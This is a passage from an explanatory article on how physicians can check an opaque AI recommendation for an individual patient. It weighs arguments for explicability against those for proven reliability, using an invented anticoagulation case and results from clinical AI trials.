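# How Physicians Should Check an AI Recommendation for an Individual Patient Without Fully Understanding Its Origin

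## The decision a physician faces when an AI recommends something

Artificial intelligence (AI) in medicine is software that takes in data or a question about a patient and returns something a physician can act on, such as a probability, a label on a scan, a proposed drug or a page of advice. An AI recommendation is an output that proposes a diagnosis, risk estimate, test or treatment for an individual patient. The physician may follow, adapt or override it, but often cannot find out how the system reached it. Sometimes the system's developers cannot find out either.

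More than 80% of the 1,692 US physicians in the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) reported using AI at work. Much of this use is for paperwork, but nearly 40% used AI to summarise research and standards of care, up 26 percentage points from 2024.

### What the physician gets to see

Risk scores are the oldest and most familiar kind of output. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, cite QRISK3, which clinicians in UK primary care use to estimate a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease before deciding about statins. They also run CRASH, a calculator for head injuries, on a hypothetical 54-year-old. It returns a 59% risk of death or severe disability within six months, with an uncertainty interval from 47.7% to 69.3%, though many calculators show only the single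 figure.

Image classifiers sort pictures into categories, such as malignant and benign skin lesions. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised more than 1,300 AI devices, of which 1,039 are imaging products, according to Applied Radiation Oncology's *Radiology AI Tools Dominate Latest FDA Device Approvals* (2026).

Other systems propose what to do. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* mentions tools that optimise the dose of a drug. *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)* describes how developers might train a model to propose treatments. They would give it a large set of past cases, each with the patient's details, diagnosis and prognosis, and with the course of treatment already marked as correct. Somebody has to decide what "correct" means when marking those cases. If it means longest survival, the model will tend to propose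 the treatments that prolong life most.

The newest kind of output is free text from a large language model, a system trained on enormous amounts of writing. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* summarises research on how 950,000 US physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners used OpenEvidence, a platform of this kind. Monthly active users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. Just over half of the queries (51.9%) concerned clinical decisions, mostly treatment and management. Clinicians often asked about matters outside their own specialty, where they have the least knowledge to check the answer against.

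### What can stay unknown

With any of these outputs, a physician may not know what data the system learned from, what rule it learned, or what produced the output in this case. These gaps are worth separating because different people can supply the missing information, and nobody can supply some of it.

Somebody collected the data and could describe them, but often no description reaches the physician. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that the public summaries for 95.5% of devices gave no demographic information about the patients on whom the developers had tested them. A physician treating an 81-year-old could not learn from such a summary whether the test included anyone over 80.

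The learned rule links the inputs to the output. CRASH is a logistic regression, an equation that gives each patient characteristic a fixed weight, so a statistician can write the whole rule down. A deep neural network's rule is spread over millions of numerical parameters, and a person can learn very little from reading them. This can hide serious faults. *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Amann, Blasimme and colleagues, 2020) describes a model from Mount Sinai hospital that separated high-risk from lower-risk patients very well from their X-rays. Its performance collapsed outside the hospital because, instead of recognising the illness, it had learned to recognise traces of the particular machine that Mount Sinai used for its intensive-care patients.

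A physician can also know in general how a system works without knowing why it labelled a particular lesion malignant. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) distinguishes the problem of understanding the logic of the model as a whole from that of understanding the grounds for a single output. *Beyond the Black Box* notes that when a network classifies a brain tumour, it is hard to establish which features of the image led to the conclusion or how the network weighed conflicting signs. A language model can write out a rationale, but the rationale is itself generated text and may contain confabulations, which are fluent but false statements. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease consultation, warns that users easily overlook them.

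An AI system is opaque, or a "black box", when its user cannot reconstruct how it reached its output. *Ethics and governance of trustworthy medical artificial intelligence* traces opacity to three sources: companies keep algorithms secret, users lack the technical training to follow them, and some algorithms are too complex for anybody to follow. Regulation can reduce secrecy and education can improve training, but neither helps with complexity. Hatherley and colleagues, borrowing a distinction from Anders Søgaard, add that experts may be unable to explain how the training data produced the model's parameters, or why a given input leads to a given output. Physicians can usually manage without the first explanation, but lacking the second causes problems when they see patients.

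### Right in general and right for this patient

System validation measures how often a system is right across a group of patients. In a case check, the physician assesses whether one recommendation is sound and suitable for one patient. Developers, hospitals and regulators can validate a system long before the patient arrives, but the physician can only do a case check once she is there.

Two basic measures in validating a system are sensitivity, the share of patients with a condition whom the system flags, and specificity, the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag. Suppose a tool with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity evaluates 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have the condition.

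| | Has the condition | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool flags the patient | 95 | 45 | 140 |
| Tool does not flag the patient | 5 | 855 | 860 |

The tool is correct for 950 of the 1,000 patients, so "right 95% of the time" is a fair description. But only 95 of the 140 patients it flags (68%) have the condition, while 855 of the 860 it clears (over 99%) do not. The 95% figure therefore doesn't tell a physician how likely a particular flag or clear result is to be correct.

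The errors may also be concentrated in one group of patients. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 patients had a recent hospital stay that never reached their records, and that 30 of the tool's 50 errors fall among them. The tool is then right for 70% of those patients and for nearly 98% of the others. The physician cannot tell from the overall figure which group the present patient belongs to. Amann and colleagues make the more general point that noisy data cause random errors in any system and training data that do not match the population cause systematic ones, so physicians will encounter both even with a fully validated tool.

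A risk score of 25% is neither right nor wrong about a single person, so risk scores need a further measure, calibration, which is the agreement between predicted and observed risk. *Risk prediction for individual patients* (van Dalen, 2026) gives the example of a perfectly calibrated score, where 25 of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 25% go on to have the event. The paper contrasts calibration with discrimination, a score's ability to rank patients who will have the event above those who will not. Researchers usually report discrimination as a number between 0.5 (chance) and 1 (perfect ranking). When van Dalen simulated 100,000 people with normally distributed risks and gave each of them an exactly correct score, discrimination was only 0.67, which many researchers would call poor or fair. Modest discrimination therefore does not show that the percentages are wrong, and anyone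 who wants to use them needs to know how well the score is calibrated.

Even with a perfectly calibrated model, a physician cannot know what will happen to an individual patient. Riley and colleagues explain that a five-year risk of death of 0.3 means that, of 100 people with the same characteristics, about 70 will be alive after five years and 30 will not, and no one can tell which group the patient will be in. This uncertainty is separate from the model's opacity and would remain even if the developers published every line of the model.

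Stier (2026), in *Lost in digitalization*, distinguishes the claim that a system has proved successful for this patient population from the claim that it has proved successful for this patient. Repeated experience can support the first claim but cannot support the second in the same way, since this patient has never before had treatment on the system's advice. Stier thinks this gap hardly matters when physicians understand the mechanism but becomes hazardous when they know nothing of it. Drug trials leave the same gap, since they did not include the patient being treated, and physicians have always had to judge whether she resembles the people who took part. Opacity makes that judgement harder because the physician may not know which similarities matter.

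Checking individual cases cannot replace validating the system. A physician who sees twenty recommendations a year should expect one error from a tool that is right 95% of the time and three from a tool that is right 85% of the time. Nobody could reliably distinguish those tools through personal experience. *AI ethics for the everyday intensivist* (Tan, Modra and Hensman, 2025) describes a sepsis-prediction algorithm that several health services installed before it had robust external validation, which is testing on patients from places or periods not used to build the algorithm. It then performed poorly elsewhere and raised many false alarms, which could lead to needless antibiotics or blood cultures.

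Automation bias can also affect the physician's decision. It is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion despite contrary evidence, or to miss what the system did not flag, which *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* calls errors of commission and omission respectively. In one study cited by *Black Box Warning*, clinicians accepted a computer's false reading of a heart-rhythm disorder in a quarter of cases, some of which led to unnecessary anticoagulants. Fluent prose may strengthen the bias, although *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no study that had tested this directly. The aim is appropriate reliance, which means accepting correct recommendations and also rejecting wrong ones, so a physician who agrees with everything does not achieve it.

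### What the physician owes the patient

None of this changes the duties physicians already had. Amann and colleagues describe these duties using the standard framework of Tom Beauchamp and James Childress. Beneficence requires the physician to seek the best outcome for the particular patient. Non-maleficence forbids harming her, whether on purpose or through excessive or inappropriate treatment. Respect for autonomy requires that she understand what the physician proposes and be free to choose according to her own priorities. A system built to maximise survival may suit one patient but be badly wrong for another who cares more about suffering less. The fourth principle, justice, requires treating patients fairly relative to one another.

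Some ethicists want to add a principle of explicability, which requires that users be able to understand an AI system and that someone be accountable for how it works. Tan and colleagues argue that without it nobody can assess a system against the other principles. But the example they give requires less than this. To judge whether a recommendation will benefit a patient, they write, a physician needs to know whether the training data adequately represent people like the patient and whether the output fits the patient's values. Good documentation could answer the first question, and talking with the patient would help a great deal with the second, even if the algorithm remained a black box.

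Physicians have never insisted on full understanding before acting. They prescribe some drugs that work reliably by mechanisms no one has fully worked out. They also act on laboratory results, and Amann and colleagues point out that although the chemistry of a test is generally well known, no one can explain why an individual result came out as it did. Stier accepts that such drugs exist but disputes the comparison with AI. He argues that a drug's mechanism stays constant, whereas some AI systems keep changing their algorithm as new data arrive, even after approval. "Locked" systems keep the same algorithm but may still draw on different sources from one day to the next.

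His reply is strong against systems that keep learning but weaker against a locked tool that always reads the same fields of the same record. Even a locked tool differs from a drug, though, because it uses only the record, while a drug acts on the patient's body, including whatever the record leaves out.

### Mrs K

Mrs K, an invented patient, is 81 and has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that allows clots to form in the heart. If a clot travels to the brain, it causes a stroke. An anticoagulant makes clots less likely but bleeding more likely. An AI tool reads Mrs K's electronic record and recommends that she start one.

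Mrs K had a gastrointestinal bleed six weeks ago, but the letter about it is missing from the record the tool read. The recommendation is therefore for a woman who matches Mrs K's record and has not recently bled. A physician who asks her about the past few months will probably learn of the bleed, but one who looks only at the screen will not. Neither the tool's overall accuracy nor a complete account of the algorithm would help that physician, unless the account showed that the tool had counted Mrs K as having no recent bleeding.

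She also tells her physician that she fears a disabling stroke more than another bleed. The record doesn't include this preference either. The bleed is a reason to hesitate, at least about timing, but her priorities are a reason to treat. Rejecting the recommendation merely because the tool lacked a letter would be a mistake, because advice based on incomplete information can still be right. The physician has to work out whether this advice is right, and there are four main ways to do so.

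One view is that the physician should rely on the tool only if she can follow its reasons well enough to judge them. Another is that proven reliability is enough, as it is for a well-tested drug, even if nobody can follow the tool's reasons. A third is that she should treat the recommendation as a second opinion and weigh it against everything else she knows about the patient. A fourth is that physicians should rarely override a well-tested tool, because they tend to make things worse when they do.

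## The view that a physician must be able to follow the reasons

The best-known version of this view comes from general AI ethics. *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society* (Floridi and Cowls, 2019) compares 47 principles from six prominent statements. Many match the four principles of medical ethics, but all six statements also include some demand to understand AI decisions and hold someone accountable for them. Floridi and Cowls made this a fifth principle, explicability, which they and their colleagues had proposed a year earlier in *AI4People* (Floridi et al., 2018). Its two parts are intelligibility ("how does it work?") and accountability ("who is responsible for the way it works?").

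On their account, explicability makes the other four principles achievable. Nobody can tell whether a system does good or harm without understanding what it does. People cannot sensibly choose whether to hand a decision over to a system unless they know how it would act in their place. After a serious failure, justice requires knowing whom to hold accountable, which means finding out why the failure happened.

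This argument is about society, and it doesn't establish who must understand the AI. A regulator or a hospital could do much of that work before any patient arrives. Defenders of the view therefore need a further argument that the treating physician must be able to follow the reasons for an individual recommendation.

### Why the physician in particular needs reasons

Amann and colleagues start from the premise that even a validated AI system still makes errors. They distinguish a general explanation, such as a ranking of the inputs that matter most across all patients, from an individual one, which identifies the inputs that mattered for a single prediction. AI systems can often provide both, and Amann and colleagues think physicians should have individual explanations wherever a mistake could do serious harm.

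Supporters of this view mainly argue that an explanation lets the physician adapt the advice to the patient. If a recommendation surprises her, she can see which factors led to it and judge whether they make clinical sense. She may find that the system relied on something irrelevant or that she had overlooked something herself. Without an explanation, she has two conflicting judgements and no good way to choose between them. Amann and colleagues, citing earlier work by Grote and Berens, warn that some physicians would then follow the machine simply to protect themselves from blame.

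They also concede that explanations help mostly with systematic errors, such as those caused by unrepresentative training data, and much less with random ones. Physicians will also rarely have time to analyse a disagreement in depth. They are not entirely clear about how strict their requirement is. They find it hard to imagine how any black box could satisfy the principle of beneficence, but when discussing the law they accept good performance alone where no explanation is possible. The weaker version is easier to defend because it obliges developers and hospitals to provide explanations only when they can.

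In *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, Chan (2023) starts from the duty, in the American Medical Association's code of ethics, to give care that is effective and respects the patient's dignity and autonomy. Chan argues that physicians cannot give such care unless they can explain their diagnoses and recommendations. This argument would hold even if the system were reliable.

One argument for this claim is that some patients reject an upsetting diagnosis because they lack information, and a physician who can explain it may persuade them to start treatment. Understanding how the physician reached the diagnosis can also give a patient some dignity in a situation she did not choose. The other argument is that a physician has to know why each treatment is an option to help a patient choose between them. Once treatment starts, side effects may tempt the patient to stop, and telling her only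 that the AI knows best is a poor response. Chan cites evidence that patients whose physicians answer all their questions are more likely to continue.

Chan allows two exceptions. A physician may use an opaque system as a "co-pilot", much as a writer uses a spellchecker, if she can independently confirm that its suggestion is right. She may also use one for a patient in a dire situation who has little to lose and gives informed consent, under terms like those for experimental therapies.

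The philosopher Alex John London objects that physicians already prescribe lithium without knowing why it works. Chan replies that they still know why they are prescribing it to a particular patient, because they know that she has unstable moods, what kind of people took part in the trials and how often the treatment succeeded. With a black box, they do not know which facts about the patient led to the recommendation. Chan admits that a list of weighted factors would probably not be an adequate explanation either, but could be a first step towards one.

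How much this view rules out depends on what the physician has to explain. Mrs K's physician can tell her why atrial fibrillation causes strokes, how anticoagulants prevent them and why they cause bleeding, without knowing anything about the tool's parameters. Chan accepts this kind of case, because a physician who consults published trials that support the treatment for the patient's condition is using the AI as a co-pilot. The prohibition therefore applies mainly to recommendations that go beyond the published evidence, such as a drug tested only for a different disease. Chan's objection is strong in those cases, because the physician could tell the patient little more than that the system is usually right.

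*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviewed 34 publications and found no consensus on whether clinical AI must be explainable, and no trend towards one. Blackman and Veerapen object that many of the arguments for requiring explainability treat using an opaque tool as if it meant letting the tool decide alone.

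Some benefits of explanation go beyond the patient being treated. Herzog (2022), in *On the Ethical and Epistemological Utility of Explicable AI in Medicine*, opposes the attitude that "whatever heals is right" partly because explicable algorithms help medical science learn from practice. That is a good reason to build explicable systems, but it does not show that a physician should refuse a sound recommendation from an opaque one.

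### What radiologists' associations ask for

Radiology adopted AI early, and its professional bodies have had to turn these arguments into guidance. In *Explicability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, Ursin, Timmermann and Steger (2021) analysed seven white papers and statements that such bodies issued between 2018 and 2020.

| Issuing body | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| Canadian Association of Radiologists (2018) | Radiologists understand the value, weaknesses and potential errors of image-analysis systems |
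| Canadian Association of Radiologists (2019) | Developers design algorithms transparently and disclose financial interests |
| French radiology community (2018) | Physicians can explain an algorithm's result to the patient |
| Royal Australian and New Zealand College of Radiologists (2019) | Radiologists can interpret the basis of a result and explain how it may affect care |
| European Society of Radiology (2019) | Radiologists understand how and why a system reached its decisions |
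| Joint European and North American statement (2019) | Patients and providers can see how systems make decisions |
| International and European radiographers' societies (2020) | Radiographers understand how algorithms reach decisions, and the probability of error, so that they can communicate findings |

These requirements differ more than they seem to. A radiologist could learn a system's weaknesses and typical errors from a training course and good documentation, which would meet the requirement in the 2018 Canadian paper. She would need an explanation of the specific output to understand why the system flagged a particular scan.

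The French position is the strictest. As Ursin reports it, a diagnosis must always have a justification, so a physician who cannot explain an algorithm's result to the patient must not use the algorithm, even as a second opinion. This goes further than Chan, who would allow the second opinion if the physician could confirm it. The French rule spares radiologists from weighing an opinion that comes without reasons, but it could also keep them from using helpful prompts. If an opaque system marks a spot on a chest scan, the radiologist may look again and see a small nodule that she had missed. She can then justify the diagnosis from the image itself, and it is hard to see how the patient would have been better off without the prompt.

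The Australian and New Zealand college lists transparency and explainability among its nine principles for AI in medicine. But none of the seven documents refers to the framework that adds explicability to the four principles of medical ethics, and Ursin argues that medicine does not need the addition because the four already cover it. Non-maleficence and beneficence cover avoiding errors, respect for autonomy covers informed consent, and justice covers a patient's claim to know why she is not getting a treatment she could reasonably expect. Ursin also argues that extra principles would make each one count for less and conflicts between them harder to resolve. Ursin still thinks the term explicability is useful, because it reminds physicians that explaining a finding takes more effort than disclosing it.

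Floridi and Cowls also think explicability matters because it enables the other principles, so the disagreement is partly about its rank. Rank can still affect decisions, because if explicability only serves the patient's safety and autonomy, a physician could accept less of it when a more opaque tool would serve those aims better. Ursin is less permissive. The paper rules out clinical use of opaque systems that lack "a certain degree of explicability", but leaves the degree to further research.

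### How much explanation a decision calls for

Ursin, Lindner and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of explicability for medical artificial intelligence*, took up that problem by working out what a physician should be ready to tell a patient. They distinguish four levels:

- **Disclosure:** whether the physician used an AI system at all.
- **Intelligibility:** how AI systems work in general, including how they learn from examples and what risks they bring.
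- **Interpretability:** how this particular system works, including its training data, its possible outputs and the patients for whom it performs badly.
- **Explainability:** why the system gave this output for this patient.

Interpretability can matter even if nobody can explain the individual output. Ursin and colleagues imagine an algorithm that recognises 15 diseases and a patient who has a sixteenth. However clear the explanation for the algorithm's choice among the 15, the physician would first need to know that the options did not include the correct diagnosis.

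According to Ursin and colleagues, physicians owe every patient disclosure, but whether they need to go through the other three levels depends on what the patient wants to know, how invasive and reversible the treatment is, and how much it could reduce her quality of life. A scan that could lead to chemotherapy calls for all four levels, while software that estimates age from an X-ray calls only for disclosure. Mrs K's case falls in between, because she can stop taking a tablet but may not recover fully from a major bleed or a stroke. That risk is a reason for her physician to be ready to go beyond disclosure.

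### What the main kinds of explanation can tell a physician

**Models simple enough to read** need no separate explanation, because the physician can inspect the rule. In a logistic regression, each factor adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the probability that an event will happen and the probability that it won't. Suppose a model for bleeding on anticoagulants starts at −3.5, adds 0.7 for being over 75 and adds 1.4 for a recent bleed. Mrs K is over 75, but her record omits her recent bleed, so the model gives her a score of −2.8, or a risk of about 6%. Adding the bleed raises her score to −1.4, or a risk of about 20%. Her physician can see that the tool left out the bleed and how much difference it makes.

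Another readable method is the nearest-neighbour model, which Ursin and colleagues describe for cancer images. It stores every training image with its label, finds the few most similar to the new image, and gives the new image the label most of them have. The physician can look at those neighbours and judge whether they resemble her patient's scan.

Ursin and colleagues say such models are less accurate than deep neural networks. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin disputes this trade-off and attributes it to poor modelling, according to Amann and colleagues, who suspect that the more complex methods do perform better for some uses.

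**Feature attribution** is a way of explaining a model that nobody can read directly. It gives each input a number for how far that input raised or lowered the output. SHAP, a widely used method, does this with a calculation from game theory. Suppose a model predicts a 4% stroke risk for the average patient, 6% given only this patient's age, 5% given only her high blood pressure, and 8% given both. Age adds two percentage points if it is considered first and three if it is considered second, so SHAP assigns it the average, 2.5. Blood pressure gets 1.5 by the same method, and the two add up to the full rise from 4% to 8%.

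These numbers describe the model's behaviour, not the causes of strokes, so treating the patient's blood pressure would not necessarily lower her risk by 1.5 points. They can also be unstable. Chan quotes London's warning that a small change in a seemingly unrelated part of the data can alter the weights considerably. Amann and colleagues add that methods that approximate a complex model are generally less accurate than a model that was readable from the start.

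**Heat maps**, also called saliency maps, apply the same idea to images by colouring the regions that most affected the output. They are probably the most common kind of explanation in medical AI, according to Ursin and colleagues, but the highlighted areas are often blurry. Researchers have sharpened them on mammograms by swapping healthy and diseased tissue in the images and using the change in the model's score to locate the important region more precisely. Even a sharp map shows only which pixels mattered. If it highlights the edge of a lump, the radiologist still has to work out whether the model responded to the shape, the density or a flaw in the image.

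**Counterfactuals** identify a change to the input that would have changed the output. In an image, software can grey out one region after another until the classification changes. For a patient record, the result might read, "If this patient had bled in the past three months, the tool would not have recommended an anticoagulant now." That would be very useful to Mrs K's physician, who can ask her whether she has bled. But many changes may alter the same recommendation, and the software may present one of no practical use, such as Mrs K being 50.

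**Language-model rationales** are explanations in ordinary prose, which physicians seem to like. Ursin and colleagues describe a system that wrote reports on hip X-rays. Physicians' average satisfaction was 7.0 out of 10 with the text, 4.4 with heat maps and 8.8 with the two together, but these ratings don't measure whether the explanations were accurate.

A large language model produces text piece by piece, each time adding a likely continuation of the text so far. If it writes the rationale after the recommendation, the rationale will tend to support the recommendation because that is already part of the text. If it writes the rationale first, the rationale can influence the recommendation but may omit other things that also influenced it. The physician cannot treat the rationale as a record of the computation in either case, but she can use it as a list of claims to check. If it mentions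 "no history of bleeding", she can ask the patient, and if it cites a guideline, she can look it up.

### Sensible reasons for bad advice

All these methods aim to show what led a model to its output, which is different from showing that the output is right. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues re-examined a well-known example, a model predicting deaths from pneumonia that had learned that patients with asthma were at lower risk. The pattern was real, but it arose because hospitals had sent those patients to intensive care, where aggressive treatment saved many of them. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit could have sent home the patients who most needed a bed. An explanation that listed asthma as lowering the predicted risk would have described the model correctly without giving a physician any reason to follow its prediction.

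Blackman and Veerapen point out the opposite problem, that a seemingly rational explanation can accompany a wrong conclusion. This is harder to notice. Mrs K's tool might list her age and atrial fibrillation as the main reasons for an anticoagulant. Both are good reasons, so nothing on the list would make a physician suspicious.

Defenders of explicability can reply that an explanation is useful even if it doesn't prove the advice right, because it can expose an absurd or missing factor. Any physician who saw that the model counted asthma as protective would have objected. Amann and colleagues make the same point about developers, with the example of an image classifier that used snow in the background to distinguish huskies from wolves. Accuracy figures alone would not have revealed the fault if the test pictures had the same backgrounds as the training pictures.

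This reply is convincing when the factors are absurd and the physician knows enough to recognise them as such. If a model gives weight to an unfamiliar laboratory value, she cannot tell from the explanation whether it reflects a real discovery or an accident of the data. How often physicians catch a wrong recommendation this way in practice is a question for experiments.

The reply is weaker for missing factors. If bleeding is not among the five most important reasons for Mrs K's recommendation, the tool may have counted her as never having bled, given bleeding little weight, or not used it as an input. A ranking of reasons doesn't distinguish these possibilities, but a list of every input and its recorded value would. A tool can display such a list even if nobody can explain how it combines the inputs. An opaque system with a well-designed screen can therefore give physicians some of what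 they hope to get from an explanation.

### What Mrs K's physician would have to do

A physician who accepts this view first finds out which patients the AI tool is meant for and what it can recommend. She tells Mrs K that the tool contributed to the advice, and compares the factors behind its recommendation with what Mrs K tells her. If the screen shows "previous bleeding: none", she will quickly learn from Mrs K that this is wrong, and can reconsider the timing of the anticoagulant with the bleed in mind. She must be able to give Mrs K the reasons for her final recommendation in her own words.

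If the tool gives no reasons, holders of this view would disagree about what she should do. Under the French radiologists' rule, she would have to disregard the recommendation altogether. Chan would let her use it as a prompt, as long as she could confirm from Mrs K's history and the published evidence that an anticoagulant was right for a woman of 81 who bled six weeks ago. Otherwise, she would have to advise Mrs K on her own judgement.

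## The view that proven reliability is enough

In 2019, Alex John London, who gave the lithium example above, made the best-known case against requiring explanations. He argued that thorough testing gives a physician better grounds for relying on a tool than an account of how it works does. Blackman and Veerapen found that two authors came up repeatedly in the papers they reviewed, Floridi in support of explicability and London on the other side.

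### Why London puts testing first

People expect experts to explain their advice partly because some experts can. A structural engineer knows why a bridge will carry a load and can calculate how a longer span would affect it. London thinks medicine is rarely like this, because physicians know much less about the causes they deal with. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked.

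Plausible causal explanations have also misled physicians. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations for breast cancer because they believed that removing more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return. A series of trials showed that they were wrong. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene, which researchers hoped would protect them. More of them developed lung cancer and more of them died than in the comparison group, and the researchers stopped the trial early.

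London then argues that clinical judgement is itself fairly opaque. Physicians adjust treatment for a patient's age and other illnesses in ways they can't fully explain, and the reasons they give afterwards may not be the ones that led to the decision. Software's error rate is at least easier to measure than a physician's.

London concludes that tested accuracy should decide which tool to use when knowledge of causes is poor. Suppose 1,000 people have a cancer, and a hospital can buy either a readable tool that detects 850 of the cancers or an opaque one that detects 900, with equally many false alarms. The readable tool misses 50 more cancers, so it leads to as many timely diagnoses only if physicians using it catch at least 50 more of the missed cancers than they would with the opaque one. The argument therefore depends on physicians' behavior as well as the tools' accuracy.

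How far London's argument applies also depends on how much is already known. Physicians can explain how anticoagulants prevent strokes, but they know much less about how the risks of stroke and bleeding balance out in an 81-year-old with several illnesses. In Mrs K's case, the argument applies to that balance of risks.

London argues that the pneumonia model that counted asthma as protective was right about the question its data could answer, which was who would die given usual hospital care. For London, the mistake would have been to use the model to decide who needed a bed without testing it for that purpose. London therefore wants each tool restricted to the tasks for which researchers have validated it, much as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions.

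This is a good answer, but relying on tests alone has a drawback. Researchers found the asthma pattern by reading a model's rules before any patient came to harm, whereas a trial of the model as an admissions tool might have revealed it through patients' deaths.

### Computational reliabilism

London's argument leaves open what makes a tool reliable enough to believe. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, answer with computational reliabilism, a theory Durán earlier developed with Nico Formanek for computer simulations. It holds that a person is justified in believing a system's result if the system is reliable, meaning it produces trustworthy results most of the time. Their example is an imaginary program that calculates chemotherapy doses. If the program is reliable, medical staff are justified in believing that a dose it calculates is right, even though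 none of them could retrace the calculation.

Durán and Jongsma take over four signs of reliability from the earlier work:

- **Verification and validation:** developers compare the system's answers with known solutions and with experimental data.
- **Robustness analysis:** researchers check whether a result reflects core features of the model or is an artefact of how they built it.
- **A history of successes and failures:** people can look at how earlier systems, and the methods used to build them, have performed.
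- **Expert knowledge:** specialists evaluate the system and judge whether its results are acceptable.

They also argue against relying on transparency. Developers often explain an opaque algorithm with a second program that produces a heat map or a decision tree. But the user then needs a reason to believe that the second program describes the first one correctly, and the second program may be just as opaque. This is a serious problem for explanations added afterwards, but not for models simple enough to read.

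In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma write that one of the commentators' most common worries was about the merits of their theory as an alternative to transparency. Their original paper is less opposed to transparency than this suggests, since it proposes adding transparency to the signs of reliability.

The four signs also differ in how strong they are as evidence. A hospital that relied on popularity and expert approval could have been badly misled about the sepsis algorithm described earlier, while validation would have exposed the problem. The theory doesn't include a threshold for how often a system has to be right. A physician would reasonably want a much lower error rate from a program that sets chemotherapy doses than from one that suggests which patient to call in first.

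### What evidence-based medicine requires

McCoy and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from evidence-based medicine, which usually ranks statistical evidence that a treatment works above reasoning about how it works. They compare demanding explainable AI to demanding to know a treatment's mechanism. Physicians prescribe paracetamol and the diabetes drug metformin, and surgeons perform gastric bypass operations, although nobody fully understands how these treatments work. They argue that explanations are valuable if they improve a tool's performance or people's trust in it, but that a well-tested tool can be evidence-based without them.

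In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote (2023) describes the reasoning behind this position as a consistency argument. If medicine accepts some kinds of opacity in other interventions, it should judge AI by the same standards of evidence.

Defenders of explicability answer that evidence-based medicine requires the physician to appraise the evidence critically and apply it to her patient, not just read a trial's result. Blackman and Veerapen, who reject a general requirement of explainability, reply that she can do this with a black box. She can examine how developers built and tested it, as she would examine a trial's methods, and compare her patient with the people in the training data. That is true when the information exists, but the FDA summaries discussed earlier seldom describe the patients.

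Their 2025 review adds two arguments. One concerns a physician who receives a treatment recommendation without reasons. If she has other relevant knowledge, she can weigh the recommendation against it and explain her decision to the patient. If she has none, she couldn't have judged an explanation anyway. This argument leaves out a common case in between. Mrs K's physician may not know enough to weigh the risks herself, but she knows enough to see that "previous bleeding: none" is false.

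The other argument is mathematical. Explainable algorithms are a subset of all possible algorithms, so the best explainable one cannot be better than the best one overall. This is correct, but the two could be equally good, in which case requiring explainability would not reduce accuracy. A hospital also chooses among only the few products on sale, and the most accurate of those for its patients may well be explainable.

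### What would count as proof

If physicians are to rely on test results instead of reasons, the tests have to be good. London wants developers to try a tool on several sets of data, look for conditions in which it fails, and then compare it with current care in trials that measure patients' health. Hospitals should keep checking it afterwards.

| Test | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
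| Cases held back from the developers' own data | The tool has learned more than its training examples | Whether it works elsewhere |
| External validation in several places | Its accuracy and calibration hold for other patients and equipment | Whether it does better than physicians |
| Comparison with physicians on the same cases | Which of them makes fewer errors | Whether patients benefit when physicians use it |
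| Randomised trial with patient outcomes | Whether using the tool changes what happens to patients | Whether the benefit will last |
| Monitoring after installation | Whether it is still accurate locally | Whether it is the cause of any change in patients' health |

Randomised trials are the hardest tests to carry out and the closest to what researchers would expect for a new drug. Two trials published in 2026 show what such tests can establish.

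### A tool that met the test

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on Sweden's MASAI trial. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women either to standard breast cancer screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. The AI sorted mammograms for reading by one or two radiologists and helped the radiologists detect cancers.

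The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening does not detect and that are found before the next round or within two years of the last one. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The trial was designed to show that the rate with AI was no more than 20% higher. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so even the upper end of the interval was within that limit. The AI also reduced the radiologists' reading workload.

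Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026) summarised the trial's result as a 12% reduction in interval cancers. The trial didn't establish a reduction, because the confidence interval ranges from 35% fewer to 18% more.

Screening with AI did have higher sensitivity, finding 80.5% of the cancers compared with 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. These figures imply that screening found roughly 340 cancers with AI and 260 without, but there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers with AI (82 compared with 93). Most of the extra cancers found with AI therefore did not reduce the number of interval cancers. Some of them would presumably have been found at a later screening, and some might never have harmed the woman. It would take longer to find out whether the earlier diagnoses save lives.

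Still, this is strong evidence by the standards of medical AI, and it does not require anyone to explain how the AI assessed a particular mammogram. The evidence supports using the AI together with radiologists, since at least one radiologist read every mammogram.

### Better notes without clearly better health

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a Kenyan trial of a language model. The trial took place in 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma, see most patients. The researchers randomly assigned 52 officers to have access to a tool called AI Consult and 51 to work without it. The tool ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, read what the officer typed into the patient's record, and offered advice on diagnosis and treatment without being asked.

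An earlier study in the same network of clinics, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

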